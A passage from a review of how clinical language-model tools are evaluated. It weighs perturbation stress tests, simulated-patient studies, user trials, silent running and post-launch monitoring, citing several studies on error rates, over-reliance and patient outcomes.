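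The review concludes that stress tests are vital for finding weaknesses, but that the evidence so far does not support claims about tools in clinical use. This conclusion is fair because most of the test cases are designed to cause errors, so they cannot show how often a tool would fail in routine use.

### Do generated errors predict real ones?

Even a plausible typo may differ from the typos people make. Moradi and colleagues found that common misspellings usually reduced model performance more than random letter errors did, but their list of misspellings came from Wikipedia, not from clinical notes.

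A hospital can test whether generated typos affect a tool as much as real ones do. It takes a random sample of misspelt messages from its own records, and a clinician corrects only the spelling. The corrected text serves as the original and the patient's own text as the changed input. If the tool's answer differs in 9% of these pairs but in only 4% of pairs with generated typos, the generated typos are too mild. The hospital should subtract run-to-run variation from both figures before comparing them.

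None of the perturbation studies described above checked whether a tool's failures under test matched its later failures with patients, so their flip rates cannot be converted into an expected number of missed emergencies. The two near-identical messages about a brain haemorrhage partly connect the tests to real use, because people received the kind of inconsistent advice that invariance tests are designed to detect. But run-to-run variation could also explain the difference in advice.

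Basu (2026), commenting on the PreA trial, writes that most clinical evaluations of language models take place in simulated settings and that evidence from live care "remains scarce".

Researchers could test the link by adapting Bean and colleagues' method: running one suite on many tools, or on many versions of one tool, and comparing each result with the rate of errors in use. A single hospital could more simply check how many of its recorded failures the suite would have caught. If the suite has tests for 5 of 20 failures, the other 15 are candidates for new tests. If it has tests for 18 but the tool passed them, those tests are too easy.

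### The case for testing anyway

Defenders of these tests still have a strong argument despite these limits, because the tests are cheap and repeatable and can find a fault before a patient encounters it. Trials with people are much slower, and a hospital can't wait for one after every update. Bean and colleagues paid their participants only £2.25 each, but they needed nearly two months to collect the data and published their results about 16 months after that.

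Tests are especially useful for rare dangers. Suppose a particular combination of drug and allergy appears in one message in 10,000. A clinic that handles 1,000 messages a week and watches the tool for four weeks has a 33% chance of seeing that combination at least once. A tester can write 50 such messages in an afternoon. A tester can also delete the allergy from an invented note to see what the tool recommends, which clinicians cannot safely do with a real patient's note.

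Rare events are hard to measure in large trials too. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they enrolled.

Developers can also make the tests more demanding without making them expensive. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models diagnosed 1,273 exam cases through simulated conversations. Ordinary simulated patients changed accuracy by at most 6 points compared with a single written question, while simulated patients with cognitive biases lowered it markedly in all six models. A developer who used only ordinary simulated patients would have missed that weakness. Only a study with people can show whether biased simulated patients predict real people's results any better than Bean and colleagues' simulated patients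 did.

A failed test is enough to justify repairing the system, once someone has ruled out a false alarm. If the system passes the whole suite, that justifies moving on to tests with people. Bean and colleagues recommend this order, with scenarios first and then increasingly realistic conditions.

### What user trials add

User trials measure what people tell the tool and what they do with its answer. Where possible, they should record people's actions instead of asking what they would do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a September 2026 review, found that studies of symptom checking relied largely on stated intentions, not on whether people followed the advice.

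A trial can measure over-reliance only if the model gives some wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions on dermatology questions with a language model's help. On some questions the model's answer or its citations were wrong, and the invitations did not mention this. The model improved accuracy overall but also led physicians to rely on it when they should not have. An average score would have shown only the improvement. Hospitals can run such a study on invented cases, so that no patient receives the wrong advice.

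A randomised trial in ordinary care goes further by measuring whether patients fare better. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, 9,691 patients saw clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, with or without the AI adviser. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and staff, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in favour of the adviser, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial found no clear benefit to patients, although staff with the adviser wrote better notes and treatment plans.

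Staff in the trial also often set good advice aside, the reverse of over-reliance. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the adviser's most serious alerts and judged only 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. Staff fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases. The experts judged that 71.6% of the staff's decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified, and at least 521 of those 716 decisions involved ignoring some or all of the advice. A test suite would have rated the adviser's text but would not have shown how staff responded to it.

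### What silent running adds

In a silent run, staff don't see the tool's answers, so a wrong answer harms nobody. The run tests the tool on the real mix of patients, the patients' own spelling and the hospital's record system. It can reveal that a field arrives empty or that long notes lose their last page.

The hospital still has to find out which answers were wrong. Reviewers who read only the cases where the tool and staff disagreed would miss those where both made the same mistake, so they also need a random sample of cases where the two agreed. Patient outcomes can also mislead. If the tool called a case routine but staff sent the patient to hospital, the patient's recovery does not prove the tool right, because treatment may have prevented the harm.

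Silent running cannot measure over-reliance, because staff don't see the tool's output. It also cannot show how patients respond to a chatbot's questions, because patients never receive them. It suits tools that sort messages or read notes far better than tools that hold conversations.

### What monitoring adds

Monitoring can cover far more cases than a trial, and it continues after launch, when patients, staff habits and the model can change. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines real conversations in four countries of the Global South, where people may use a chatbot in place of a clinician they cannot reach. It rates 33% to 48% of answers about symptoms and care for a condition as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of answers to general health questions. In every country, more than half of users received at least one high-risk answer.

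A developer can use those proportions to decide where a suite needs the most cases. The proportions could not have come from invented cases, because the tester decides how many of each kind to write.

Monitoring is less useful for explaining problems than for finding them. In the same study, the share of high-risk answers rose with each model generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The newer models may have given riskier advice, or people may have begun to trust them with more serious questions. Giving an old and a new model the same stored questions, with the users' consent and identifying details removed, would help distinguish between these explanations.

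A hospital also has to look for failures actively. A patient whom the tool wrongly tells to stay at home may turn up days later at another hospital, where nobody will know that a tool was involved. Regularly reviewing a random sample of "routine" messages, and calling some of the patients, would find cases that staff complaints do not. It is also worth tracking how often staff override the tool. A fall from 8% to 1% could mean that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped checking it, and a reviewer has to read some of the accepted answers to tell which.
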